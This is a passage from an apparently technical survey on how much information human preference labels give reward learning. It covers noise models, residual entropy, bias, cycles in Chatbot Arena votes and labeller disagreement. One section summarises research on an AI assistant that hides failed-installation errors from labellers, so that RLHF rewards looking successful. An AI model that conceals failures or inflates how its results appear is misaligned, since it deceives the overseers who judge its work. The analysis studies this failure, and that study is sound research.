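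If errors are permanent, a perfect ranking may be impossible. Gu and Xu cite earlier work showing that when each pair can be compared only once, no method can sort a long list with near certainty at any positive flip rate. In the eight-outcome example, suppose the company collects all 28 labels at a flip rate of 10%. Someone then reveals which two drafts hold the top two places, which two hold the next two, and so on, but not the order within each of the four pairs. Only the direct comparison between the two drafts in a pair helps determine their order, because both have the same relation to the other six. Each direct comparison is right with probability 0.9, so all four are right with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Even with this extra help, the company gets the ranking wrong at least 34% of the time. The minimum of 27 labels for a 5% chance of error did not take permanent errors into account,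 and when errors are permanent, even all 28 labels are not enough.

A nearly correct ranking is still possible. For flip rates below 1 in 16, the earlier work gives a method that very probably misplaces no item by more than a constant multiple of log n positions.

The summarisation project provides some evidence that labellers' errors are partly independent. Labellers agreed with researchers on 72% of comparisons, and taking the majority of three labellers raised this to 77%. If everyone had the same error rate and erred independently on equally hard pairs, the majority would have matched the researchers 78% of the time. If some pairs were clear and everyone labelled the rest at random, the majority vote would not have improved agreement. The lower estimate, about 0.36 bits per label at 73% agreement, therefore looks more realistic for that kind of data.

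The same person can also make different errors at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat comparisons of personalised answers after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of 29 where they had first chosen "slightly better". If a person's two choices were independent given the right one, 68% would mean a flip rate of 20% and 0.28 bits per label. The sample is small, and some people may have really changed their minds, but they were clearly not repeating fixed mistakes.

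### Noise that reveals the size of a preference

Error-free labels cannot show the size of a lead, but labels with Bradley–Terry errors can, and the information in each is easy to calculate. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B but not whether A leads by 0.5 or by 2 in reward, and considers the two equally likely. The labeller picks A with probability 0.622 if the lead is 0.5 and 0.881 if it is 2. The learner therefore expects A with probability 0.752, and the information in one label is

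H₂(0.752) − ½[H₂(0.622) + H₂(0.881)] = 0.809 − 0.742 = 0.067 bits.

Telling the two leads apart with a 5% chance of error takes 0.71 bits, which requires at least 11 labels. The best test needs about 28, and the labels' errors must be independent. If the learner does not know which outcome is better, and both directions are equally likely, a single label gives no information about the size of the lead. The learner can infer the size only from how repeated answers split between the two outcomes.

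Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that noisy choices can reveal arbitrarily more information about a reward than error-free ones. In their example, one action has a reward of any whole number from 1 to N, and the other has a reward of 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, which reveals nothing about its reward. A person with Bradley–Terry errors takes it with a slightly different probability for each possible reward, so someone who knew that probability exactly could identify the reward, gaining all log₂ N bits. Learning the probability exactly would take infinitely many labels, each of which still carries at most 1 bit.

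Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, found the same effect when recovering a table of ratings from yes-or-no answers. Very different tables can produce identical answers when there is no noise, but suitable noise makes the problem solvable, and sometimes the yes-or-no answers allow the same order of accuracy as the original numbers. They compare this to dithering, in which engineers add noise before rounding a signal to preserve, on average, details smaller than the rounding step.

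The value of the extra information depends on how accurate the error model is. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various systematic biases and found that treating them as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of bias often gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the Bradley–Terry model measures importance at all. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The model assigns both improvements the same large gap in reward, although one matters far more. They also point out that real datasets usually have one label per pair, which cannot show how often people would choose each answer. (A reward model can pool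 evidence from similar pairs, but then it relies on its own idea of similarity.)

They instead asked labellers how much they would pay for the better answer, which took roughly 6–10% longer. The amounts had a more peaked distribution, with thinner tails, than the Bradley–Terry model implies. Training on them reduced the squared error in predicting new amounts by 56% compared with training on choices alone. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since only one of the models was trained on amounts. Even so, asking directly for the size of a preference seems to take less labelling than collecting enough mistaken choices to infer it.

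### Why a 50–50 label may carry nothing

When labellers split evenly between two outcomes, the outcomes may be almost equally good, or one may be much better in a way that labellers do not notice. For example, labellers who skim two medical answers may choose each half the time, even though one recommends a dangerous dose in an otherwise convincing paragraph.

Xing describes both cases with one formula. If Δ is A's lead in reward after careful thought, the probability that a labeller picks A is

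σ(η + βΔ).

Here β measures attention, and η is any bias unrelated to the reward, such as a preference for the first answer. When η = 0, setting β = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model, while β = 0 means the labeller is completely inattentive and the label is an uninformative coin flip.

For small β, Xing proves that the information in one label is approximately

½ q(1 − q) β² Var(Δ),

where q = σ(η) and Var(Δ) is the variance of the lead under the prior. (The result is in natural units, and dividing by 0.693 gives bits.) Information therefore falls with the square of attention. Suppose there is no bias and Δ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The table shows how much one label says about which outcome is better, and Xing's lower bound on the number of labels needed to find out with at most a 5% chance of error.

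| Attention β | Entropy of label | Information in label | Labels needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.044 bits | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.0018 bits | 325 |
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column comes from the requirement that, for a chance of error of at most α and leads of δ or −δ,

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ tanh(βδ/2)].

For small βδ, the right-hand side is close to 4(1 − 2α)²/(βδ)², so reducing attention by a factor of ten multiplies the number of labels by about a hundred. Dividing the 0.71 bits required by the information in each label gives somewhat stronger minimums of 5, 17 and 397 labels. Alovisetti and colleagues find a similar square law for full rankings. When the errors are large compared with the smallest gap that matters, the number of labels needed grows with the variance of the errors divided by the square of that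 gap.

The law also applies to measuring the size of a lead, Δ. The Fisher information in each label determines how precisely many labels can measure Δ, and Xing shows that it is at most β²/4. When answers are close to evenly split, 100 labels measure the lead with a typical error of 0.2 at full attention and 2 at a tenth of full attention.

Those figures assume that β is known. If it isn't, the learner cannot distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people tend to miss. For example, labellers choose A 55% of the time if its reward is higher by 0.2 and β is 1, or if its reward is higher by 2 and β is 0.1.

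People can differ greatly in attention. In the experiment with tilted bars, the estimate of β ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. If two bars differed by one step and were equally likely to be closer to the target, a label from the first participant would carry 0.036 bits about which was closer, and a label from the second would carry 0.66 bits, about 19 times as much. The experiment cannot separate attention from eyesight or effort, but a learner that treats all labellers alike will misjudge the evidence from both participants.

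In Xing's general bound for many candidate objectives, each label also counts in proportion to β² when attention is low. A thousand labels at an attention of 0.1 give about as much information as ten at full attention. If spending twice as long on each comparison doubled a labeller's attention, a team would get half as many labels in the same working time but about twice the information.

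## Check for uncertainty that more labels cannot remove

Random errors make each label less informative, but enough labels can make up for them. Other problems limit what even unlimited labels can reveal. A team should check for these problems before deciding how many labels to buy.

### Residual entropy

Suppose labellers compare answers that differ in accuracy and length, and their labels fit the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of 1 for each point of accuracy and 0.5 for each extra paragraph. The labellers may value accuracy and length in those proportions, or they may value only accuracy but be swayed by long answers. Both explanations predict the same probabilities for every comparison. A learner that initially assigns them equal probability will therefore still do so after a million labels, and more labels will never remove that one bit of uncertainty.

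That bit can change what the system should do. If answer A is one point more accurate than B but three paragraphs shorter, labellers pick B 62% of the time. B is the better answer if they really value length; otherwise, A is.

An objective R and a labeller model together determine a table T, which gives the probability of each answer to every comparison the project could ask. Unlimited labels with independent errors reveal T and nothing more. The *residual entropy* is the uncertainty about R that remains once T is known, H(R|T). Since R affects the labels only through T, the data-processing inequality gives

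H(R|L) ≥ H(R|T)

for any number of labels. To calculate the residual entropy, list the plausible combinations of objective and labeller model, group those with the same table, and average the entropy of R over the groups. Combinations that share an objective and differ only in the labeller model do no harm.

If the prior odds between two such explanations are nine to one, more labels leave them at nine to one, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, compares this to choosing between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour either theory, so a physicist who only wants predictions can use either. The choice matters for preferences, because an AI system that maximises the wrong preferences may behave very differently.

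A flat learning curve does not prove that there is residual entropy. If two objectives predict that the first option will be preferred 50% and 51% of the time in the only useful comparison, each label carries about 0.00007 bits, and telling the objectives apart with a 5% chance of error takes at least 10,000 labels. The curve would look flat for a long time, even though enough labels would eventually distinguish the two.

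### What behaviour reveals without assumptions about people

The best-known argument that behaviour cannot reveal what people want is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner is given the exact policy, as if it had unlimited data, and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

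"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. It also cites an earlier result that, whatever the learner does after observing the policy, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour then include these:

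- the person wants nothing and acts from habit
- the person wants to take exactly the actions they take
- the person wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three explanations contain almost nothing more. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability and the reversal adds three bits, the odds are eight to one in favour of the unreversed version, which leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty between the two.

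The theorem shows that behaviour rules out no reward function, but behaviour can still carry information about the reward. How much it carries depends on the prior over planners. If all planners are equally likely, every reward function makes every policy equally probable, and in the eight-outcome example all 15.3 bits remain. Suppose instead the learner assumes that the labeller has the same unknown flip rate for every pair, and that this rate is not 50%. Unlimited labels then leave only the customer's ranking and its reverse, because a ranking with a flip rate of 10% predicts the same labels as the reversed ranking with a flip rate of 90%. The learner can remove this last bit of uncertainty by assuming that people pick the better option more than half the time. If the learner keeps a 1% probability that people pick the worse option more than half the time, 0.08 bits remain.

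Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observation alone cannot establish them. A comment on the forum post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Drinking coffee may be a mistake, and the person would rather do without it, or avoiding heroin may be the mistake, since someone who tried it would probably want more. Each theory fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable account of human error, but people reject the heroin theory because of what they already believe about each other.

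The premises of the argument about simplicity are less secure than those of the theorem. The argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could devise a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the three above, which is plausible, but they support this only qualitatively. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include many such details.

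### Separating reward from bias and attention

Xing reaches a similar conclusion for comparisons, using the same formula, σ(η + βΔ), where Δ is the lead, β is attention and η is bias. If every pair of outcomes can have its own bias, any reward function fits any set of labels. Suppose labellers pick A over B 73% of the time, for log odds of 1. With β = 1, A could lead by 1 with no bias, or trail by 3 with a bias of 4 in its favour. Eight outcomes give 28 observed probabilities and 28 biases to adjust, so any reward function can be made to fit perfectly.

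The conclusion changes a great deal if the biases are more constrained. Xing also considers labellers who have no bias but whose attention varies from pair to pair in unknown ways. Their labels still show which outcome is better in every pair with an uneven split, but not how much better. If a company compares all 28 pairs, finds no even splits and needs only the ranking, no residual entropy would remain.

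A bias may also follow a single known feature, such as length. If attention is known and constant, only the weight on that feature remains uncertain. In the earlier example with ten weights, each specified to one part in a hundred, at most 6.64 of the 66 bits would stay unknown.

A project can remove some biases by design. If labellers favour whichever answer comes first, the team can show each pair in both orders. Suppose they pick A 88% of the time when it is first and 50% when it is second. The log odds are 2 and 0, so A's lead over B is their average, 1, and the bias is half the difference, also 1. Swapping the order does not remove a bias toward concise answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position. Xing shows that a bias like this, which shifts each outcome's score by an amount fixed for that outcome, fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and becomes part of the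 learned reward.

Labels also cannot tell a near-tie from a large difference that people tend to miss, and Xing gives a precise version of this for one comparison with no bias and unknown attention. If q is the probability that the labeller picks A, the Fisher information matrix for Δ and β is

q(1 − q) × [ β², βΔ ; βΔ, Δ² ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its determinant is zero and its rank is at most one, so labels measure only the product βΔ. This is less serious when the same attention applies to every comparison. If the products for two pairs are 1 and 2, the second lead must be twice the first, and only the overall scale is missing. The result does most damage when attention varies with the pair.

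### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller may also misjudge an outcome because they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software on a user's computer and can hide the error message if the installation fails. The labeller sees only the log, and a log without errors could mean that the assistant left the system untouched or that it hid a failure.

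In their model, the labeller judges each log by the expected reward of what might have happened. Suppose the rewards are 0 for an untouched system, −3 for a visible failure and −4 for a hidden one. A labeller who thinks a clean log is equally likely to come from an untouched system or a hidden failure values it at −2, and so prefers it to a visible failure 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary RLHF treats these labels as judgements of what actually happened and learns to reward hiding the failure, even though a hidden failure is the worst result. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons the method learns to score events by how good they look to the labeller. When this leads to a suboptimal policy, the system makes its results look better than they are, gives up reward to make a good impression, or does both.

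A learner that knows the labeller's beliefs can treat the value of −2 as an average. But 0 and −4 have the same average as −2 and −2, or 2 and −6, so these labels cannot show how bad a hidden failure is. Lang and colleagues call what remains the *ambiguity*. They show that it can be large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret, but that it disappears in some settings. Here it would disappear if labellers also judged a log that they interpreted differently. Suppose a suspicious gap in the log convinces them that a hidden failure is 90% likely, and they value that log at −3.6. Only rewards of 0 and −4 fit both values. (All of these are relative to the visible failure, since comparisons never settle the overall level.)

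It is hard to know someone's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs by features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment they cite, people watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew these people believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the labeller's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough to span every combination of features that the environment allows. They also show that the learner doesn't need an exact model of beliefs if a more general one can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building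 such a model from a large pretrained AI system. The work is purely theoretical, and its main results assume that the learner knows the score a person would give to every observation, which is far more information than a set of comparisons provides.

### Evidence from outside the labels

Different evidence can remove uncertainty that more of the same labels cannot. In the example about accuracy and length, the team could ask people directly whether a longer answer is better when accuracy is equal. One honest reply could supply the whole missing bit, if people know what they prefer.

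Response times are another source of information. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training method in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that must adapt to a new person from a few examples. It proves that labels alone are not enough for these models to adapt correctly to everyone, and that adding response times solves the problem.

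Both use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, or a simplified version of it. Evidence for A drifts up or down at a rate equal to A's lead Δ, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a or −a and the person chooses. The probability of choosing A and the average decision time are

σ(2aΔ) and (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ).

When a = ½, the probability of picking A is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. We can estimate only the product aΔ from labels alone. A careful labeller with a = ½ and a lead of Δ = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time, as does a hasty labeller with a = ⅛ and a lead of Δ = 2. But the hasty labeller decides 16 times as fast, so we can tell the two apart by their decision times.

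Response times cannot resolve every ambiguity. If labellers are slow to notice a large difference, they accumulate evidence slowly, and both their answers and their response times look like those for a small difference. A liking for long answers may speed up choices just as a real preference would. When the texts are long, reading also takes up most of the response time, and the learner has to subtract it somehow.

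Eye movements may give some evidence about bias. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing analysed, when people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same increase as for a full step of real difference. But people may look longer at a bar because they already favour it, so the bias itself could be smaller than this.

People who are still learning can also reveal more about their preferences than experts. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a person who presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows the buttons make no difference reveals nothing by pressing them. A beginner who prefers apples will press the same button again after getting an apple and switch after getting a banana.

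Giles and Chan also simulated a small task with four reward functions that lead an experienced person to behave identically. After 500 demonstrations, an experienced demonstrator had revealed none of the 2 bits needed to tell them apart, while one who was still learning, and made few random choices, had revealed practically all of them. The four functions were shaped versions of one another, so the same behaviour was best under all of them. These bits would be useful only if the reward function were later applied in another environment.

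### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues tested more generally whether biases hide what people want. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including excessive optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. Each simulated person acted in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions. The reward function had three weights with four possible values each, which gives 64 candidates, or 6 bits. The learner was given the type and strength of each person's bias, observed up to 30 actions and updated its probabilities exactly. Its average log loss (−log of the probability it gave to the true reward function) therefore equaled the conditional entropy.

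For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength left the learner less uncertain about the reward function than perfectly rational behaviour did. Strong optimism was the most informative. A rational person often does the same thing under many different reward functions, while a biased one may not.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. The driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the learner has to find out which of four possible weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges whatever the weight is, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if the weight is high enough. The paper's figures are in natural units (nats), and the second column converts them to bits. The last two columns come from a separate test with a method that finds a single best set of weights.

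| Steps planned ahead | Information gained, out of 2 bits | Similarity of learned weights to true weights | Driving score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The reward weights learned from the most short-sighted driver were the most accurate, but those learned from the driver who planned five steps ahead produced the best driving. The test used only one reward function, so this difference may mean little.

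These results show how much a learner could gain from a correct model of the bias, but a wrong model can leave it worse off than its prior, as in the simulations mentioned earlier. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes random errors but no short-sightedness concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness gave better results than assuming none. Giles and Chan found something similar on a grid with 25 candidate reward functions. A learner that mistook a beginner for an experienced person gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. When the beginner's own learning rule was of an intermediate kind, a learner that got only the details of the learning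 process wrong usually gave the true function a probability of 20% or more.

### A judgement formed only once

Cao describes human feedback as a two-stage channel in which a person first turns what they want into a judgement and then expresses that judgement as feedback. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback cannot carry more information about the objective than either stage lets through. Cao's lower bound on the loss does not depend on dataset size, but it applies to a learner with a single feedback signal (see the earlier discussion of Fano's inequality).

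A similar limit does hold for unlimited labels if the labeller forms a judgement once and answers every question from it. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely objectives, which take 10 bits to tell apart, and the judgement contains 4 bits about the intended one. However many questions the learner asks, at least 6 bits of uncertainty remain, and by Fano's inequality it picks the wrong objective at least half the time. If the labeller instead forms a fresh judgement from the objective for each comparison, more labels can keep adding information.

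Cao's own assumptions fit neither case. Each sample in the dataset has a new target, and both stages run afresh for each sample. The total information grows with the number of samples but is spread over equally many targets. This describes a system that gets one piece of feedback from each of many users with different wishes, rather than a project that collects many labels about one fixed objective.

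In real projects, people may still form some judgements only once. If all the labellers follow only a written guideline, their labels carry no information about any part of the objective that the guideline leaves out. If each labeller forms a separate view once, the number of people matters as well as the number of questions. At 4 bits per person, 10 bits requires at least three people, and more if they share the same misunderstandings.

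### False certainty

A learner's calculated entropy is only as reliable as its model of the labeller. If that model is wrong, the calculated entropy can fall to zero while the learner converges on the wrong objective.

Suppose people want accurate answers, but when the less accurate answer in a pair is longer, its length sways them into choosing it 60% of the time. The learner considers two equally likely objectives, "accuracy" and "length", and assumes a flip rate of 20%. Each choice of the longer answer multiplies the odds in favour of "length" by 4, and each choice of the more accurate one divides them by 4. After 50 labels on such pairs, with 30 for the longer answer and 20 against, the odds are about a million to one in favour of "length". The learner calculates a remaining entropy of 0.00002 bits, but it favours the wrong objective, and it would need 20 bits of evidence for "accuracy"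 just to return to its starting odds.

Checking the learner's predictions would reveal this particular mistake. If people valued length and had a flip rate of 20%, they would choose the longer answer 80% of the time, but they actually choose it 60% of the time. The learner's loss is therefore 1.12 bits per label, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing. Its labeller model predicts a loss of only 0.72 bits, so a team should compare the predicted loss with the loss on new labels.

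But a good fit does not prove that the objective is right. Suppose the learner also estimates the flip rate from the labels. It settles on "length" with a flip rate of 40%, which fits the labels perfectly. The correct explanation, "accuracy" with a flip rate of 60%, fits equally well, but the learner has ruled it out by assuming that people pick the better option more often than not. That assumption removed the last bit of uncertainty in the eight-outcome example, but here it is false. A learner that allowed for labellers swayed by length would keep both objectives as possibilities and report the remaining uncertainty correctly. The team would then know to look for a different kind of evidence, such as judgements from people who had checked the facts in each answer.

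## Count information when labels contradict one another

Real datasets contain labels that no single ranking can satisfy, such as A over B and B over A, or A over B, B over C and C over A. One person may have made random errors or have preferences that form a cycle or shift with context, or several people may want different things. Each cause changes the count of bits differently, and also changes what "the intended objective" means.

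### One objective, none or several

If one person has a fixed objective and makes random errors, R is a single reward function and the contradictions only waste labels. Suppose the learner considers both answers to a question equally likely and asks it twice, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The two labels conflict 18% of the time, in which case they cancel out and leave the full bit of uncertainty. The other 82% of the time they agree and leave only 0.10 bits. On average, the two labels together supply 0.74 bits.

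A person may also actually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function fits these preferences, because r(A) would have to be greater than itself. The intended objective must then be something more general, such as a table of the preferred outcome in every pair. The eight-outcome example has 28 pairs, so there are 2²⁸ such tables. If all are equally likely, the entropy is 28 bits instead of 15.3, and the learner has to ask about every pair because no answer follows from the others.

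Some apparent contradictions disappear once the learner knows the context. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of a listener who wants calm music while working and a favourite singer's distracting songs while relaxing. This person has a separate reward function for each context, and learning both takes up to twice as many bits as learning one. The problem is harder if the listener starts one of the singer's songs at work and keeps listening on impulse. This behaviour fits both the impulse and the considered wish, so someone has to decide which is the intended objective.

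Labels may also contradict one another because a rater has no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers carry no bits about R. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. If they would pick A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, which is still worth measuring. In two feedback datasets, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Removing any group of raters would reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%.

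If several people have different objectives, "the intended objective" can mean the full set of their objectives or some combination of them, such as the average reward. More labels cannot determine which combination is right, because that is a decision about whose wishes count.

### The loop test

Random errors can produce a cycle by accident, so a test for real cycles has to use the probabilities of the answers. Write ℓ(A,B) for the log odds that the labeller picks A over B. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is r(A) − r(B), so the rewards cancel around any loop:

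ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = 0.

Xing proves the converse for any connected set of comparisons. If the log odds sum to zero around every loop, some reward function reproduces them exactly. Setting one outcome's reward to zero and adding the log odds along a chain of comparisons from it to another outcome gives that other outcome's reward. All chains to the same outcome give the same reward because every loop sums to zero.

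Preferences can fail the test even if the majorities form no cycle. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under a Bradley–Terry reward they should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they pick A over C only 73% of the time, the log-odds around the loop sum to 1. A labeller with a consistent ranking and a flip rate of 10% on every pair also fails, with a sum of 2.2. A non-zero sum therefore rules out a Bradley–Terry reward but does not prove that anyone's preferences are incoherent.

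When the test fails, we can split the log odds into a part that a reward function can represent and a cyclic part that it cannot. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced this split to the study of rankings. Least squares gives the rewards whose differences come closest to the observed log odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part. For eight outcomes, the 28 log odds split into seven free numbers for the reward part and 21 for the cyclic part.

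In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when labels contradict one another, ordinary training finds the reward function whose predicted probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the real ones, weighting each pair by how often the data compare it. That divergence, in bits per label, is the extra loss that the cycles cause. Xing finds that when the log odds are small, it is about one eighth of the average square of their cyclic part, measured in nats.

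### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Cycles can make the fitted reward reverse a ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people notice some differences more easily than others. Perhaps B and C have the same layout, so C's mistakes stand out next to B, while A looks different from both. The table uses one set of values that produces the reversal, assuming people compare all three pairs equally often.

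| Pair | True lead | Log odds | Share choosing the better outcome | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |

The best-fitting rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the learner ranks B first. The differences around the loop sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, but under any reward function they must sum to 0. Least squares subtracts a third of the excess, 0.67, from each step, which turns A's lead of 0.4 over B into a deficit of 0.27. The best-fitting rewards give A a smaller deficit but the same ranking. Encoding the labels with them takes 0.06 more bits per label than with the true probabilities.

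The result also depends on how often the project compares each pair. If B-C and A-C comparisons are equally common, the least-squares fit ranks A first only when more than half of all comparisons are between A and B. Collecting more labels in the original proportions would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong order.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in the Chatbot Arena votes, treating each language model as an outcome. After Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds. To see how much of that could be sampling noise, Xing simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%.

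The best reward function lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 51 bits over all the votes. This is close to the 0.0038 bits per comparison that the one-eighth rule predicts. Much of this loss is also noise, and correcting for it leaves about 0.0013 bits per comparison, or 20 bits in total. A single score per model therefore describes these votes very well on average, even though the test rejects it.

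The evidence for cycles weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and disappears if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. Coding prompts had the largest excess of cycles, 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but each subject had too few votes for a reliable test. Xing also warns that the platform chose which models to compare, and that the votes combine many prompts and voters. The results fit the theory that attention varies between comparisons, but they do not show that attention caused the cycles.

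Combining voters' rankings can produce a cycle even when each voter is consistent. Suppose three people rank the outcomes ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The fitted reward is the same for all three outcomes, so it predicts an even split on every pair and loses 0.08 bits per label. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that cycles in language models' own choices can arise this way, and uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to recover the separate orderings.

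### Counting bits for several people

If k people have objectives R₁ to Rₖ, the learner's total uncertainty satisfies

H(R₁, …, Rₖ) ≤ H(R₁) + … + H(Rₖ),

with equality if the objectives are independent. Learning all of them can therefore take up to k times as many bits as learning one. Ten customers with unrelated rankings of the eight drafts have 153 bits of entropy between them, and each needs at least 16 error-free comparisons, for a total of 160.

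The total is much smaller if people mostly agree. Suppose each customer's ranking is either a common ranking or that ranking with one adjacent pair swapped. The common ranking takes 15.3 bits, and each customer then has eight possibilities, which take 3 more bits. Ten customers therefore need at most 45.3 bits.

Pooling labels across people may require a minimum number from each person. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) considers people who each have their own ideal point in a d-dimensional space but share one way of measuring distance. If each person makes d comparisons or fewer, and the items are in general position (no special alignments), the answers provide no information about the shared distance measure, however many people take part. This is true even if the answers are exact numbers rather than choices, because any distance measure can fit the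 data with a suitable ideal point for each person.

### Why labellers disagree

Errors explain only a minority of the disagreement in recent preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair. Labellers had clearly diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the reasons, and often found more than one per pair.

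| Reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Even the last row is about mistakes in the answers, which labellers may miss or weigh differently, not about misclicks. Ghafouri and colleagues add that labellers may interpret the question differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both can answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions would help more than learning separate objectives. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey, makes a related distinction between systematic variation, which a model can learn, and random variation, which it cannot.

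The conversion from agreement rates to bits assumed random errors and gave about 0.36 bits per label at 73% agreement. If instead nobody errs but 16% of people dissent from the majority on each question, a label from a randomly chosen person still carries 0.36 bits about what the majority wants, because a dissenting label misleads the learner just as an error would. But the label can carry a full bit about that person's own objective. Asking someone else the same question then adds information, but asking the same person again does not.

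### What anonymous labels lose

Many projects pool their labels without recording who gave them. Suppose two customers with unrelated tastes each say whether they prefer draft A or draft B. Their answers carry 2 bits if the names are recorded, but only 1.5 bits if they aren't, because the data then show only how many customers chose A.

When anonymous labels contradict one another, they may not reveal which rankings people have. Suppose half the customers have one ranking of the eight drafts and the other half have the exact reverse. There are 20,160 such pairs of rankings, or 14.3 bits of uncertainty, and every pair gives an expected 50–50 split on all 28 comparisons. Even unlimited anonymous labels therefore can't show which pair is correct. If the learner also knew which labels came from the same person, 16 error-free comparisons with one customer could supply all 14.3 bits.

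Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way labels reveal only the average preference for each pair. An even split can come from people who answer at random, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people who consider the options equal but have to pick one. No test on the anonymous labels can distinguish these cases, so a project can't use the labels alone to decide whether to average out the noise, serve the camps separately, or ask another question.

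### Hidden context and the Borda count

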